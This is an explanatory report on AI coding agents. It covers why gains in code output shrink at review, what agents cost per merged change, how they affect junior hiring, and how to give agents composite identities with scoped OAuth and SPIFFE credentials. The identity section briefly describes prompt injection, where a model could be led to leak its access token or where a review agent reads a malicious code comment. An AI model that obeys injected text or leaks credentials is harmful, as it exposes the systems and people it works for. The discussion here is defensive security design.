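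More releases may not mean more software in use. New apps in the Apple App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and Google Play's long decline in new apps reversed. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new apps over their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or users haven't found them.

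### Why a tenfold gain can shrink to 26%

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into a process to what comes out. In their version, each step combines the previous step's output with new effort. A pull request, for example, needs both commits and someone to check that they belong together and work as intended.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, adding more of one input can raise output without limit even if the other stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

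With that elasticity and human effort held fixed, the formula for one step is:

growth in output = [w × m⁻³ + (1 − w)]^(−1/3)

Here m is how many times more material arrives from the previous step, and w is the weight of that material in the step's output. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

Suppose agents produce ten times as much code, reviewers put in the same effort as before, and the two inputs have equal weight. Then m is 10 and w is 0.5. Ten to the power of −3 is 0.001, so the bracket comes to 0.0005 + 0.5, or 0.5005. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26, so output rises by only 26%.

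| Material from the previous step | Rise in output, w = 0.5 | Rise in output, w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 21% | 43% |
| 10 times as much | 26% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 59% |

With equal weights, doubling the code produces most of the possible gain. Adding more agents after that does little unless the human side changes. If reviewers also became twice as productive, the same tenfold increase in code would raise output to 2.5 times its original level.

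The weight that best fits the data is about 0.75, which makes the limit for a single step 59% rather than 26%. But a gain in writing code shrinks at each of the several steps it must pass through. Demirer and colleagues fitted the weight and the elasticity to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. Starting from autocomplete's 228% rise in lines, the formula predicts rises of about 54% in files touched (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%).

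The formula fits well, but this is less impressive because it has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. It also assumes that every step works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call the formula highly stylised and the evidence from it suggestive. Some of the drop could have causes other than overloaded people. For example, developers might use easily produced code for experiments they never meant to release.

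Agents increase output in the middle of the chain by more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code. Async agents raised pull requests much more than commits, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. A gain made later in the chain has fewer steps left to shrink it, so a modest improvement in review could increase releases more than a large improvement in writing code.

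### What happened inside companies

Companies offer a better test of whether agents help a team finish its work than public GitHub projects do, because many of those are hobby projects and some have only one developer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the issue tracker Jira.

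Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted agents at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm does so in September, the second firm's progress between those months shows roughly what would have happened at the first without agents. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

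Their main measure of finished work is the number of resolved Jira issues. An issue counts as resolved once the code for it is running in the live product. They also count "epics", which are whole features or projects.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November, and Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The August figure for review time comes from *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news article about the study.

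| Effect of adopting agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |

The August version estimated a slightly positive effect on finished work and ruled out only increases of more than 12%, so it does not show that agents had no effect. The November estimate is just above 12%. Agents may have become more useful in the five extra months, but the set of firms also changed, so the difference between the versions is weak evidence of improvement. In both versions, finished work grew far less than code.

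Counting resolved issues would understate a team's output if agents let it take on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton tested for this in the August version by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time didn't change after firms adopted agents.

The effects on code are much smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found. Chen and Stratton suggest this is because they measure whole firms, where some engineers barely use the tools, while the GitHub study follows individual adopters.

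The August version found no significant change in employment. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The method would also miss a fall that affected adopters and non-adopters equally. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring.

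### Why queues grow faster than submissions

A modest rise in pull requests can greatly lengthen the wait for review. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day on average and seven arrive. She has capacity to spare, but changes arrive at random and some take longer than others, so queues still form. Under the standard assumptions for such a queue:

average time from submission to finished review = 1 / (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

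With seven arrivals a day, this gives 1 / (10 − 7), or 0.33 days, which is 2 hours and 40 minutes in an eight-hour working day. If agents raise arrivals by 25%, to 8.75 a day, the average time more than doubles to 1 / (10 − 8.75), or 0.8 days, which is nearly six and a half hours.

The reviewer's idle time explains this. At seven changes a day she is free 30% of the time, and she uses that time to catch up after busy periods. At 8.75 changes a day she is free only 12.5% of the time, so a backlog from Monday morning may still be there on Tuesday. If ten changes arrive a day, the queue has no stable average length and tends to keep growing.

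Reviewers can shorten waits considerably by sharing a queue. Two reviewers with separate queues of 8.75 changes a day each would keep authors waiting 0.8 days on average. If either reviewer could take any change, the average would fall to about 0.43 days. But reviewers often can't replace each other. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of reviews in the November data came from someone who already knew the code. A new hire or a colleague from another team adds little capacity until they have learned the system.

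The queue example exaggerates the delay at the average company. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time to approval rose by 56.1%, but the formula gives a larger increase in approval time for a reviewer who is already busy 70% of the time. Companies may have started with more spare review capacity, and they also moved people's time into review. Chen and Stratton estimate in their November version that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

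### More changes or worse drafts?

Reviewers could be falling behind because agents submit more changes or because each change needs more correction. The length of the queue alone doesn't show which. If the reviewer who receives seven new changes a day returns one in five of everything she reviews to its author for another round, she has 8.75 reviews a day, including repeats. She would have the same load if submissions rose by 25% with no returns. If both happen, she has almost 11 reviews a day and can never catch up.

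A team with more good changes than it can review needs more reviewers or fewer agents. If the drafts are poor, the team would do better to have agents test and correct their work before anyone else sees it.

Chen and Stratton's results suggest that both are happening. Submissions clearly rose, but so did the work on each one. In the August version, requests for revisions nearly doubled. In the November version, comments per change rose by 38.6%, and reviews took 58.5% longer once a reviewer had started. Larger changes don't seem to be the main reason. Lines of code and pull requests grew by similar percentages in both versions, which implies the average pull request became only about 6% longer.

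The labour estimates support the same conclusion. If time spent on review rose by 43.4%, it grew faster than the number of pull requests, and waiting times should have fallen unless each review had become harder or less efficient. But the estimates depend on assumptions about how engineers divide their time, so they aren't conclusive.

Stricter rules could also slow reviews. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. A rule like that lengthens the review queue even when the code is flawless. A single interview can't show how often this happens.

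Other studies disagree about the size of agents' changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some find AI-written pull requests larger than human ones, while others find them smaller and more focused. Many of these studies use the same dataset, and their results depend on which agents and projects they include.

Slower review may mean that reviewers are checking the code carefully. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had earlier argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew that claim after reading the November version. The typical firm in the data had evidently put more effort into review. He adds that bug reports are a poor guide to outages, which the study doesn't measure.

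*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using the tools and eventually reached 1.5 times the earlier level. The gain came ten months after the order and tracked how much each developer had used the tools. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more changes than human reviewers did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

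That firm may have avoided long queues by reviewing less carefully, which a count of merged pull requests wouldn't reveal.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Neither of the two large studies randomly assigned agents to developers or firms. Developers may take up a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more productive than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that don't use AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were briefly more active but showed no lasting change in commits. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run, though some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if the entire 23% were bias, it would explain only a fraction of the 109% rise for sync agents.

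The same check is less reassuring for releases, because the estimated gain from agents is about 20% and a much smaller bias could matter. Releases also rose gradually after adoption, which fits the delay between writing code and releasing it but makes the cause harder to identify.

Firms that adopt agents early may differ from the rest in ways that affect their output, such as better management or faster growth. The staggered comparison removes differences that stay constant over time, but it can't remove the effect of a new head of engineering who brings in agents and reorganises code review in the same month. Woodruff points out that firms that pay to monitor their engineering may also be better organised than most.

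The choice of comparison can even reverse a result. Jellyfish, working with OpenAI, compared companies' weekly results at different levels of AI adoption. Moving from no adoption to full adoption was associated with a 113% rise in pull requests per engineer, from 1.36 to 2.90, and a fall in median cycle time (the time a change takes to reach production) from 16.7 hours to 12.7. These figures suggest that AI speeds up delivery, but Jellyfish sells the tools that produce such figures, and heavy adopters may have been faster to begin with. Chen and Stratton's before-and-after comparison accounts better for existing differences between companies. Both results could still be correct, because cycle time and time to approval are different measures.

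Randomised trials avoid most of these problems but have been small or narrow. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes the best-known one, by the research group METR. In early 2025, experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR later estimated the gain from newer tools but couldn't establish how large it is. The trial is now a poor guide to what agents can do, but it still gives good reason to distrust developers' estimates of the time they save.

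Both large studies also measure finished software by counting things such as releases and resolved issues. A release may be a new product or a corrected spelling mistake, and resolving an issue may not bring in any customers. Demirer and colleagues do not measure quality directly, and their data leave out the internal software that many companies depend on. Agents could be helping in ways the counts miss, for example by letting a team clean up old code that nobody has filed an issue about.

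### Could better agents loosen the bottleneck?

The gap between written and finished code reflects what agents could do when the data were collected. Demirer and colleagues studied people who started using agents in 2025 and followed their work to March 2026. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits fell and then levelled off during most of 2025, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Those users had adopted the tool months earlier, so the better model is a more likely cause of the rise than growing experience.

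A better model can help reviewers as well as authors. If its drafts contain fewer mistakes, fewer changes need a second review. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, the researchers behind the GitHub study say that better AI will be able to address the bottlenecks. Their results offer some support, since each generation of tools has helped with later stages of the work than the one before.

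Review agents have so far not prevented approval delays. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and approval still took longer than before. Most respondents to the LeadDev survey also reported that people did most of the reviewing. The delays might have been worse without the tools. The 79.1% figure also doesn't measure how much each firm relied on them, since a firm that tried a review agent on one project could count as an adopter.

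Suppose a review agent let the reviewer in the queue example handle 15 changes a day instead of 10. With 8.75 changes arriving a day, the average time per change would fall from 0.8 days to 0.16. But she would have to skip much of her own reading to work that fast, and the review agents tested so far miss too many bugs for that.

In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton project that if review improves only at its current pace, software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, they project a rise of 341.4%. These are scenarios from a model rather than forecasts with a track record. They assume that coding keeps getting faster for five years and that no other obstacle, such as deciding what to build or finding users, replaces review as the main constraint. Use of new apps has been flat, which suggests that other obstacles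 already exist.

Woodruff worries that the larger number will tempt managers to make review look faster by letting through changes nobody understands. The damage may not show up until something breaks months later.

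## What does a team of agents cost, and how does it change hiring?

For an ordinary code change, the models usually cost much less than the time of the engineer who supervises them. Most developers' monthly AI bills are still small next to their pay, although bills are rising fast and a few are enormous. The best evidence on hiring, which predates today's agents, suggests that companies adopting AI coding tools hired fewer junior software engineers but didn't dismiss more people.

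### The price of one merged change

One sensible measure is the cost per merged pull request, which is everything a team spends on AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes it merges after review. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) summarises the case for it. Teams should also track defects and rework, or cheap but careless changes will seem like good value.

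Companies that sell models charge by the token, a short chunk of text. Because an agent resends its whole record at every step, most of the tokens are text the model has read before. The companies store this text in a cache and charge less for rereading it. The table uses the prices that Jellyfish gives for Anthropic's Opus models in the first half of 2026. It assumes that the writing agent takes 80 steps to fix the payments bug and that its record averages 50,000 tokens.

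| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread from the cache | 4,000,000 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Stored in the cache | 160,000 | $6.25 | $1.00 |
| New input, not stored | 20,000 | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| Written by the model | 20,000 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | 4,200,000 | | $3.60 |

The proportions are realistic. In Jellyfish's data, rereading makes up 96% of tokens, and the code that the model writes makes up 0.4%.

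The whole change costs far more than $3.60. Suppose an experienced engineer costs her employer $120 an hour, or $2 a minute:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing agent | As above | $3.60 |
| Review and security agents | $1.50 each | $3.00 |
| Test agent | | $1.40 |
| CI | Five 20-minute runs at 1 cent a minute | $1.00 |
| Supervision | 20 minutes | $40.00 |
| Later repair | 5% chance of a three-hour repair | $18.00 |
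| Total | | $67.00 |

The models account for $8, or 12% of the total. Halving their price would save as much as two minutes of the engineer's time.

This assumes that the first attempt succeeds. In May 2025, Microsoft began trying GitHub's background agent on the core code of .NET, its software platform. According to daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*, better set-up instructions raised the share of successful pull requests from 41.7% to about 71%. Each merged change therefore needed an average of 1.4 attempts instead of 2.4. If each attempt costs $49 (everything in the table except later repair), the cost per merged change falls from about $136 to $87. Better models may explain some of the improvement over those ten months.

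### When another reviewing agent pays for itself

An extra reviewer saves money by catching bugs that the team would otherwise have to repair later:

saving per change = chance that a bug remains × share of those bugs the reviewer finds × cost of a later repair

In the example, 5% of changes still contain a bug after the existing reviews, and each later repair costs $360. If another review agent would find 15% of these bugs, it would save an average of 0.05 × 0.15 × $360, or $2.70 per change. If the agent costs $1.50 per change to run and raises one false alarm that takes the engineer a minute to dismiss, at a cost of $2, the review costs $3.50. The team would lose an average of 80 cents per change by adding it.

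The extra agent breaks even when a later repair costs about $467, or nearly four hours of the engineer's time. A bug that charges customers twice could easily cost $5,000 in refunds and lost business. At that cost, the agent saves $37.50 per change, so even a $20 review would be worth buying. A team can reasonably use several reviewers on its payments code and one on an internal report.

The false alarm costs more than the model does. Without it, the extra agent would pay for itself on ordinary changes too.

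### What companies spent in 2026

*The State of AI* (Pardinas, 2026) reports that at a typical company in Jellyfish's data, the median user's monthly bill rose from about $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. The average across all users was $248 in May, and the top 1% spent at least $2,452. In spring 2026 the heaviest user's bill at times exceeded $12,500 a month, roughly what a junior developer earns in the United States, but it didn't stay that high. Jellyfish also sells software for managing AI costs.

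The average seems about right, judging by a separate figure. Rojas (2026) reports in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* that Claude Code's daily cost per developer at large companies had risen from $6 to $13 within months. Over 21 working days, $13 a day comes to $273.

Of the users Jellyfish tracked, 84% never ran more than two agents at once, so most of these bills don't come from people running teams of agents. Larger teams can cost much more. Tokens per user rose by 648% when built-in support for multiple agents arrived in August 2025.

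AI spending has grown faster than some companies expected. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April, according to Newsroom America. The Pragmatic Engineer's *token spend breaks budgets* describes two companies whose spending rose about tenfold in six months. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, but OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay list prices.

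The research firm Gartner predicts that AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028 (Davison, 2026, *AI coding costs set to outstrip developer salaries*). The average bill of $248 would have to grow about fiftyfold just to match a junior developer's pay. That would take 14 months if it grew as fast as the median bill, which rose sixteenfold in ten months. That pace will probably slow, because the median bill started from almost nothing and companies have begun to cap usage.

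### What extra spending buys

Jellyfish's *Is tokenmaxxing cost effective* compares developers by how much they spent on tokens in the first quarter of 2026. The bottom fifth spent about $3 each and merged 11 pull requests on average, while the top fifth spent $1,822 each and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the cost per merged pull request at $0.28 for the bottom fifth and $89.32 for the top fifth.

Heavy use looks wasteful in those figures because they leave out the developer's pay. A developer paid $12,500 a month earns $37,500 in a quarter. With pay included, each pull request cost about $3,400 in the low-spending group and $1,700 in the high-spending one, so the extra tokens were worth the money if they caused the difference.

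Heavier token use probably caused only part of the increase in merged pull requests, because developers with more coding to do will both spend more and merge more. A merged pull request also isn't necessarily useful. Across 324 companies, Jellyfish found that output rose quickly with the first 0.7 million tokens per user and then mostly levelled off.

Spending can also rise because companies reward it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* reports that Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, worth $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, while an internal leaderboard ranked employees by token use. People near the top were producing throwaway work, and Meta scrapped the leaderboard after public criticism. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* warns that a token count stops measuring real work once it becomes a target.

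### Two rewrites led by single engineers

Large rewrites are among the clearest cases of one engineer with many agents finishing work that would once have needed a team. Bun is a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), its creator describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust.

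| | Bun | Copilot's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Model bill | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Merged as | One change of about a million lines | 128 pull requests |

GitHub's schedule and pull-request count come from InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The cost comes from the headlines that Jovanović (2026) examines in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a November 2026 article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that a team supported GitHub's engineer, who thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Sumner's estimate for Bun was three engineers for a year.

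Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Two agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. At first, agents sharing a folder disrupted each other's work with Git commands, so Sumner banned those commands. When a mistake kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

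For Bun's rewrite, the model cost more than the engineer's time, the reverse of the usual balance. Even if Sumner worked 12 hours a day for all 11 days, his time at $120 an hour would come to about $16,000, a tenth of the model bill. Nobody read all million lines, and the project relied instead on tests with more than a million assertions, which passed on all six platforms before the merge. The rewrite still broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code switched to the new version (quoted in Willison, 2026).

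Rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. The Rust compiler catches many mistakes immediately, and the work splits into files that agents can translate in parallel. The engineer has few product decisions to make. A new feature usually has only one of these advantages, the compiler.

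Both projects also had expert supervisors. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, and he didn't have to pay for the tokens because he works at Anthropic. Another engineer with the same budget would be unlikely to get the same result on an unfamiliar system with weak tests.

### When AI joins the hierarchy

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to Garicano's hierarchy of workers and problem solvers. The effects depend on how much the AI knows and whether it is autonomous (able to do tasks by itself) or non-autonomous (able only to advise a person who does them).

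| Kind of AI | What people do | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, about as knowledgeable as a worker | Move towards specialised problem solving | The most knowledgeable |
| Autonomous, about as knowledgeable as a solver | Move towards routine work | The most knowledgeable |
| Non-autonomous | Do the routine work with AI advice | The least knowledgeable |

A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose an agent can solve 80% of tasks and an engineer needs a quarter of the agent's task time to help with each of the rest. By the span formula, she can supervise 20 agents. If she can solve 95% of tasks, she raises each agent's success rate by 15 percentage points. Across 20 agents, that adds three solved tasks in the time an agent takes to do one, compared with the 0.95 she would solve working alone. An engineer who can solve 82% of tasks adds only 0.4 by supervising, less than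 the 0.82 he would solve alone. Supervising agents is therefore much more productive than working alone only for people who know considerably more than the agents do.

A beginner who can solve 30% of tasks could solve 80% by following the advice of a non-autonomous AI. If computing is plentiful, the advice costs almost nothing, because the AI has no other use. The beginner gains a great deal, and the expert's help becomes less valuable. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is still higher when AI is autonomous.

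Today's coding agents mostly fit the first row of the table. They do routine work while engineers handle exceptions, so the model predicts a shift towards senior work. As agents improve, the second row may become more relevant.

### Who companies hire

The strongest evidence on hiring comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference presentation by Raymond and Dillon (2026). They study 5,425 large companies that used GitHub's platform for businesses. Companies that bought Copilot were already hiring more software engineers, so simply comparing them with companies that didn't buy it would mislead. Raymond and Dillon therefore use the dates when each company's existing GitHub contract came up for review. GitHub had set those dates before Copilot's launch, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot.

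A review raised the share of companies with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points within a year and reduced technical hiring by about 8%. If the fall came entirely from companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, their technical hiring fell by about 36%, and their hiring of junior software engineers by an estimated 45%. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures, technical headcount, or the hiring of accountants, who don't use Copilot.

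The estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 3% to 65% for technical hiring and 1% to 85% for junior software engineers. They also cover early effects in 2023 and 2024, before Copilot could complete tasks alone.

Because of that timing, the result fits poorly with Ide and Talamàs's model, which predicts that non-autonomous AI helps beginners most. But the model describes earnings across a whole economy in which everyone works, while Raymond and Dillon measure hiring at large companies. Some of the juniors may have found jobs elsewhere.

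In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton offer evidence against a shift to senior work. They classified about 17 million tasks at 500 firms. Coding work that AI could readily help with made up 54% of an average worker's tasks before firms adopted Copilot or Cursor, and that share rose by one percentage point afterward. They conclude that firms still need engineers who code, not mainly senior staff or managers. This study also covers interactive tools. Their later work on agents found no significant change in employment.

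The studies can both be right. A company might hire fewer juniors while giving its existing engineers slightly more coding to do.

### Where future supervisors will come from

Junior engineers have usually learned by fixing small bugs and having colleagues correct their work. Agents now do many of those fixes. Suppose a company needs ten new senior engineers a year to replace those who leave, and half of its juniors become senior after five years. It has to hire 20 juniors a year. If it cuts that by 45%, it will hire 11, and five years later it will gain only five or six seniors a year. It could recruit the rest from competitors, but not if they have made the same cut and are short of seniors too.

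Experience seems to matter when directing agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, the success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

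The same data support a more hopeful view. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, and people outside software did almost as well as software engineers on coding tasks. Future supervisors may therefore need a working knowledge of a field such as payments or medicine more than years of coding experience. Junior engineers with agents could also take on larger projects earlier and see more of a system than they would by fixing small bugs.

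But most of those sessions probably involved one person working with one agent, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the code held up later. Supervising several agents on a live payments service requires noticing what all of them missed, and juniors may not learn to do that by accepting finished code. Companies could have juniors review agents' changes alongside a senior colleague, but this takes up senior engineers' time, which is already the bottleneck. If promotion takes five years, a company that cut junior hiring in 2024 won't run short of senior engineers until about 2029.

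## Under whose identity should an agent act?

A coding agent should usually act under a composite identity, which names both the agent and the engineer it works for and allows only the actions that both are permitted to take. An agent that runs on a schedule, rather than at an engineer's request, needs its own identity. In practice, many agents use an engineer's login or a key that several programs share, because that is the quickest way to get them working.

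### Four questions about one commit

Suppose the writing agent in the payments example pushes a commit. The company needs to answer four questions about it:

| Question | Usual name | Answer for the payments fix |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting? | Identification | The writing agent, on its 412th run |
| How do we know? | Authentication | The agent proved that it holds a key issued to it |
| What may it do? | Authorisation | Push to its own branch, but not merge |
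| Who answers for the result? | Accountability | The engineer who started the run |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission for an action without learning who gave that permission. The company, rather than a technical system, has to decide who is accountable for an agent's change, and respondents to the LeadDev survey disagreed about who that should be.

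Identifying an agent is difficult because "the writing agent" can mean a program or one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that this distinction came up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. If an engineer runs the writing agent on ten bugs, all ten copies may have the same name. If one goes wrong, she needs to stop that copy and find its commits without disturbing the other nine, so each run needs a unique number in addition to the agent's name.

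### Four designs, four events

In the simplest design, the agent uses the engineer's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency, says it has become common for people to share their credentials with agents, or to run agents on their computers under their own accounts. Other systems then can't distinguish the agent from the person.

Several agents can instead share a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. For example, all five payments agents might log in as "payments-bot". A company can also give each agent its own identity, with separate credentials and permissions, or combine the agent's identity with the engineer's for each run.

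The table compares the four designs on the same four events.

| Event | Engineer's account | Shared service account | Agent's own identity | Composite identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credential leaks | The thief can do whatever the engineer can | The thief can do whatever any of the agents can | The thief can do what that one agent can | The thief can do only what both the engineer and the agent can |
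| The engineer leaves | Closing her account stops the agent | The agent keeps running, and she may still have the key | The agent keeps running, perhaps with nobody responsible for it | The agent can't act for her any more, but still works for others |
| The agent starts another agent | The second agent gets her full access | The logs can't separate the two agents | The logs show both agents, but the second may have more access than the first | The second agent's token can name the engineer and carry fewer permissions |
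| Someone audits a bad commit | The commit shows the engineer, even though an agent wrote it | The commit shows a bot, but not which agent or who asked | The commit shows the agent, but not who asked | The records show both the agent and the engineer |

The shared account does badly on every event. Its permissions have to cover the agent that needs the most access, so the review agent, which only has to read code and comment, could also merge changes. If the key leaks, replacing it interrupts all five agents.

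When an agent uses an engineer's account, closing that account after the engineer leaves also cuts off the agent, although this may stop a job that the team still needs. The greatest weakness of sharing the account is the damage a leak can do, since an engineer's account often gives access to far more than one repository.

A composite identity also keeps the number of accounts down. A company with 30 engineers and five agents would have to manage 150 accounts if it created one for every pair. With composite identities it has 35, and combines an engineer's with an agent's whenever a run starts. The main disadvantage is that every system the agent uses has to accept a credential that names both, and many accept only one name.

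### How an agent gets and uses a token

Most of these designs can use access tokens, which have nothing to do with the tokens of text that model companies charge for. An access token is a short piece of data that a program presents to prove that it may do something. OAuth 2.0, the most widely used standard for granting such access, works roughly like this for the writing agent:

1. The engineer signs in and starts the agent.
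2. The agent's harness proves its own identity to an authorisation server, a program that issues tokens under the company's rules.
3. The server works out what this run may do and issues a token. The token lists the engineer, the agent, the permitted actions, the service that may accept it and the time it expires. The server signs it, so any later alteration is detectable.
4. The model asks to push some commits. The harness attaches the token to the request and sends it to the code platform.
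5. The platform checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, then accepts or refuses the request.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, requires that the model never receive the agent's token, because prompt injection could otherwise cause the model to reveal it.

Many agents still use an API key, which is essentially a long password for programs. It usually works until someone replaces it, and NIST notes that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief can use a stolen key that lasts 90 days for up to 8,640 times as long as a token that lasts 15 minutes. But a thief's program can merge a harmful change in seconds, so even short-lived tokens need narrow permissions.

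A stolen token normally works for anyone who holds it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, makes the program sign each request with a private key that never leaves the machine. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key.

Short token lifetimes also help when an engineer leaves. A 20-minute run with 15-minute tokens needs one renewal, which the server can refuse if the engineer's access has ended. Until then, the old token may still work, because many services check only its signature and expiry time. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes CAEP, a standard that lets systems notify each other immediately when access ends. A service that receives this notice can then block the agent before its token expires.

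### Where the agent's first credential comes from

In step 2 the harness proves its identity, which seems to require a password that someone has stored on the machine. That password could leak too. Workload identity avoids the problem by checking what a program is and where it runs. (A workload is any running program that needs access to other systems.) SPIFFE, an established framework for this, works as follows:

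1. The company registers a description of the review agent, such as the software package it should run from and the group of machines it should run on.
2. When the agent starts, a SPIFFE component on the machine asks the operating system and the cloud platform for facts about the new process.
3. If the facts match the description, SPIFFE issues a certificate with the agent's name in it, along with a new private key.
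4. The agent presents the certificate to other systems and proves that it holds the key.
5. SPIFFE replaces both before they expire.

Nobody has to store a password or remember to change it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this approach for agents. They would give each agent exactly one such name, which should not change while the identity exists.

SPIFFE's check covers the program and its environment, not whether the agent's decisions are sound. A review agent that has just read a malicious comment in the code still runs from the right package on the right machine, so it still gets its certificate. SPIFFE also identifies only the agent, so a company that wants to identify the engineer too has to combine it with OAuth.

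### Permissions that shrink with each delegation

A composite identity limits a run to the overlap between two lists of permissions, and a careful company adds what the task needs as a further limit:

permissions of a run = engineer's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means "whatever appears on both lists". If the agent starts another agent, the same rule applies, with the first run's permissions in place of the engineer's. In the table, the writing agent starts a search agent to find every place that handles payment keys.

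| Permission | Engineer | Writing agent's limit | Writing agent's token | Search agent's limit | Search agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read payments code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push to a branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Merge into payments | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read refunds code | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

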